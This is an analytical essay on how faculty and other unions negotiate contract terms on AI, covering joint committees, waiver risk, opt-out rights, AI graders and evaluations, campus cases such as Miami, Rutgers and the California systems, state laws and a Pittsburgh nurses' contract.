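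A softer obligation has already worked in Washington State, where the contract at the Community Colleges of Spokane requires both sides to "engage in discussions surrounding AI going forward". When new AI features became available in the colleges' online course system, staff decided not to turn them on because the two sides had not discussed them. The union's president, Jason Eggerman, credited the contract. But the features were optional and easy to leave off, and a college that had already paid for a system might be less willing to wait for discussions.

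Notice is also more useful if the union learns what the software does. Heartland Community College in Illinois must disclose vendor contracts, intended functions, data collection and possible effects on faculty roles when its joint AI committee asks. At a company whose workers belong to the United Auto Workers, local leaders review planned technology, including uses of AI, twice a year. Regular reviews have an advantage over a 60-day or 90-day notice because they don't depend on managers deciding that a change is big enough to report.

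AFT's model contract includes a right to audit generative AI systems, which would let a union check whether the vendor's description is true. To audit an AI grader, the union could have professors mark a sample of essays independently, then compare the grader's error rates for different groups of students.

### How a joint committee can weaken a union's right to bargain

A committee can look like a harmless first step, and universities find it easier to accept than a ban. The danger for the union is waiver, which means giving up a legal right by agreement. It could happen like this:

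1. The contract provides that a joint committee will discuss concerns about AI.
2. The university announces an AI grading system, and the union demands to bargain over it.
3. The university answers that the two sides already bargained over AI and agreed to handle it in the committee.
4. If the labor board or an arbitrator accepts that answer, the union can raise its concerns in the committee, but the university can ignore the committee's advice.

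The university's argument would be stronger if the contract also stated, as many contracts do, that it settles every subject the parties could have raised. A short committee clause that never mentioned bargaining rights would help the union, because the union could say it had agreed only to talk.

Some contracts allow the committee's work to count as bargaining. Kresge, Rader and colleagues' *Resource Guide for Addressing AI in Higher Education* collects examples from many industries. In one federal employees' contract, the parties may by mutual consent "fulfill the collective bargaining obligation" through cooperation. Another makes a workgroup's written agreements binding on both sides. Such a committee has real power, but its members may be technology enthusiasts or critics with no negotiating experience, and they could settle a workload question without a vote of the union membership.

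Delay can also make the union miss its best chance to act. If the committee meets once a year, as Oregon State's does unless both sides agree to meet more often, the university could buy, test and launch a grading system between meetings.

Oregon State's agreement limits the risk of waiver by preserving the union's usual rights under the contract and its right to bargain over the effects of AI. The National Center for the Study of Collective Bargaining thinks the agreement may also preserve a right under Oregon law to bargain over the decision to use AI. Pitt's faculty could ask for similar wording, which would cost the university no money, but it is unsettled whether Pennsylvania law gives them such a right.

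### Miami University: from a committee to a ban

Faculty at Miami University in Ohio have tried both routes. In October 2023, during talks on the first contract, their union made a broad proposal, *Intellectual Property, Copyright, & Artificial Intelligence*, which called for "human faculty" to retain authority. The union, the Faculty Alliance of Miami, is affiliated with the AAUP and the AFT. In April 2024 it asked only that the two sides write a memorandum on AI within six months of ratifying the contract.

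Miami University and the Faculty Alliance of Miami signed an agreement on AI that June. Their *Memorandum of Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (2024) commits them to "meet and discuss" a process for reviewing AI's impact and lets them propose guidelines on particular tools for the university to consider. A similar text for librarians followed in 2025. The union can take a violation to arbitration, but the university complies by holding the discussion, so an arbitrator has little to enforce.

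FAM's new proposal for the second contract would restrict the use of AI in union members' work, in faculty evaluations and in connection with their intellectual property, according to Miami University's *Bargaining update March 11 and 12, 2026* (2026). It would also define academic freedom to include the freedom to use AI or abstain from it. FAM also asked for bans on replacing faculty with generative AI or using it to evaluate them, and for notice of any planned use that affects teaching or research. The university rejected the language twice.

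The administration's reasons for refusing are unclear, but its other proposals suggest which powers it wants to keep. Its proposed management rights include deploying "instructional resources" and deciding how to deliver academic services, which could easily cover AI. It also proposed that policies the trustees adopt under Ohio law should prevail over any conflicting part of the contract. If the union won a ban on AI evaluation but accepted that clause, a later trustee policy might override the ban.

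In June 2026 a union opinion piece, The Miami Student's *College students should be taught by human professors, not AI* (2026), complained that the administration would not agree "even to these minimal protections". The old contract expired at the end of that month. The Miami Student's *FAM frustrated as negotiations with university drag on* (2026) reported that by September the two sides had bargained for nearly six months without reaching a new one. AI is unlikely to be the only obstacle, since the union first asked for raises of 4% a year and the university offered 1%.

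### Rutgers and the protection of course materials

The faculty union at Rutgers, New Jersey's state university, presented a proposed contract article on educational technology on April 30, 2026. The article is mainly meant to create a committee that gives faculty and management an equal say in decisions about technology. It would also let faculty opt out of a tool as long as they meet students' teaching and accessibility needs, and it covers surveillance, workload, job security and the use of a professor's digital likeness.

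According to Rutgers AAUP-AFT (2026), management acknowledged that there were serious technology issues to address. It said that laws and security needs might conflict with limits on surveillance, and it seemed wary of giving the committee a role in purchasing. The purchasing concern is substantial, because a university may need to replace a failing or insecure system quickly. The union could answer it by exempting emergencies and small purchases. Britt Paris (2026), a Rutgers professor on the union's executive council, wrote in *Meeting the Moment* that the union was still waiting for a counterproposal in June. It is unclear whether management has responded since.

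Paris also described a dispute at Arizona State University that shows how a clause on course materials can fail to achieve its purpose. Faculty there reported that the university had taken their recorded lectures from its course website without consent. An AI application combined the recordings with assignments and syllabi, and the university offered the result to students for a fee.

"Union Proposal E" would bar the university from using such materials "to train AI". Training usually means adjusting a model by exposing it to examples. An application that searches old lectures and rearranges them may not train anything, so Arizona State could have followed that rule and still built its product. Pitt's April draft on staff intellectual property is somewhat broader because it covers both developing and training AI. The safest wording would require consent before the university puts the materials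 into any AI system it offers to students.

A narrower clause in the University of Michigan's agreement with its librarians, archivists and curators bars the university from using AI to reproduce an employee's voice or likeness without written consent. The clause would stop the university from creating a digital double of a librarian for training videos without her consent, but it would not prevent an AI-generated presenter with a different face and voice from reading her script.

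### California's two university systems

Lecturers at the University of California (UC) proposed a contract article on classroom technology on April 16, 2026. They teach 30% to 40% of the system's credit hours, according to their union, UC-AFT, and they object that administrators alone decide which technologies to use. Job security is a more pressing problem for many of them. UC-AFT's *Bargaining Updates* reports that 48 lecturers in UC Irvine's humanities school, about three-quarters of the total there, received layoff notices in summer 2025. When the union made its second job security proposal in May, the university countered with the existing terms.

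In July the two sides agreed to extend the current contract for a year in return for a 4% raise. The extension got the lecturers money quickly but removed some of the pressure to settle new subjects. On August 27 the union presented six more proposals and challenged the university on layoffs. No agreement on the technology article is known.

The lecturers have also protested a plan to move some language teaching online through a shared network of UC campuses. One instructor could then teach students at several campuses, which threatens jobs even though no AI is involved. A limit on class size or a guarantee of work would help these lecturers, but a clause that covers only AI would not.

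At California State University, the faculty union (CFA) and management disagreed in July partly over where to put the AI terms. The union wanted an article in the main contract, while management proposed a side memorandum that would expire with the contract, according to CFA's *Bargaining Talking Points* (2026). Management also wanted to keep the right to introduce, test, change or drop AI systems, and it refused to rule out replacing the work of counselors, librarians and coaches with AI. As at CUNY, employees outside the classroom had more trouble getting protection than those who teach.

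An expiry date can be reasonable for rules about a fast-changing technology. But if the protection expired with the contract, the union would lack it during the next round of talks, when it might need to resist a new system.

### If AI teaches a section of first-year writing

Suppose a part-time instructor teaches three writing sections, and the university gives one of them to a chatbot. The grievance would be simplest under CUNY's clause, because nobody with a staff title is teaching the section. The university could respond by naming a full-time professor as the instructor of record and having her check in occasionally. The dispute would then be about how much a person must do to "teach" a course.

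The Eastern Illinois memorandum's ban on layoffs doesn't apply to the instructor, because she has lost a third of her work but still has a job. Her best argument is that the university reduced her appointment level. She would have little trouble showing that the reduction was a "direct result", since the chatbot took over the section she lost, but she would still have to show that the word "should" binds the university. If the university waited until her appointment ended and then didn't offer her the section again, it could argue that it hadn't reduced her appointment.

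Rowan's wording would help her more, as long as all three sections were part of her base workload. An arbitrator would have to decide whether the demand at Miami, not to "replace" faculty with AI, covers replacement in one course or only in a whole job. A union could avoid that dispute by writing "replace a faculty member in all or part of any course".

### If faculty must use an AI grader

An instructor whom the university orders to grade with AI needs a right to refuse. Rules about who teaches and bans on layoffs don't help her, because she is still teaching. Michigan's librarians have a right to refuse, based on their "independent professional judgement", and Miami's union has asked for one as part of academic freedom. The simplest version is in "Union Proposal E", which lets faculty use AI in their teaching but doesn't require them to.

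The Rutgers opt-out is more limited because it has a condition about students' needs. A university could argue that consistent grading across 40 sections of first-year writing is a teaching need. That argument would be fair if students in some sections were getting much lower marks for similar work. The contract would need to name someone, such as a faculty committee, to decide when the argument is good enough.

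The right to refuse also covers only the instructor's own use of AI. It would not stop the university from running the essays through the software itself and sending students the scores. Preventing that requires a clause giving the instructor of record final authority over every grade.

Refusing without such a clause could be risky. Miami proposed to widen its strike ban to include withholding grades and refusing to submit required assessments, and to deny pay to anyone who did either.

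### If AI summaries feed a renewal decision

In the third case, a dean reads an AI summary of three years of student comments, visits one class and decides not to renew an instructor. The dean would almost certainly win under the St. Paul wording, because the class visit means the decision did not rest "solely" on AI-generated material. The clause would usefully prevent an automatic dismissal based on a software score, but few administrators would admit to deciding that way.

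Miami's proposed ban on evaluating faculty with generative AI would probably cover the summary. It might also apply to a dean who used a chatbot to correct the grammar in an evaluation she wrote herself, so the administration could reasonably ask for an exception. A compromise would bar AI-generated summaries and scores from the evaluation file and require the dean to cite original comments. The instructor could then check whether four critical comments out of 90 had become "students found the course disorganized".

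Any such rule depends on disclosure. An instructor can't file a grievance over a summary she has never heard of, so the contract should require evaluators to state whether they used AI and to keep what it produced.

### State law and a nurses' contract

California has settled one of these questions by law rather than bargaining. Assembly Bill 2370, a 2024 law, requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the state's minimum qualifications. The law covers every community college in the state and doesn't expire when a contract does. Like CUNY's clause, though, it doesn't prevent larger classes, AI grading or vacant posts.

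HB1859, Illinois legislation for community colleges, requires a qualified individual to teach each course and bars a college from using AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member. Without the first requirement, the word "sole" might let a college satisfy the law with a short weekly message from a person.

A similar law in Pennsylvania would protect faculty at Pitt and the State System even if their unions won nothing on AI.

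Nurses at Pittsburgh's Allegheny General Hospital took a third approach in the three-year contract they ratified on October 26, 2026. About 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners there belong to SEIU Healthcare PA. Their contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, intended to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette also called the AI terms a first. The exact wording doesn't appear to be public.

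The nurses had leverage that Pitt's faculty may not have. Eleven days before ratification, 99% of those voting had authorized a strike. Their main issue was staffing, and the union said the hospital's patient numbers were rising dramatically each year. The AI terms were part of a large settlement that included a $35 million investment in wages and higher staffing levels.

The link to staffing ratios is the part most worth copying. If a contract requires one nurse for every four patients, software that halves the time spent on records doesn't change how many nurses the hospital needs. The union can check compliance by counting nurses and patients, without proving what caused a vacancy. For professors, the closest equivalent is a limit on class size, together with a rule that a union member must teach each section. Unlike a promise never to cut jobs, these terms would let a university offer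 fewer sections when enrollment falls. Pitt would probably resist them, since its management rights proposal to the staff union reserves control over class size.
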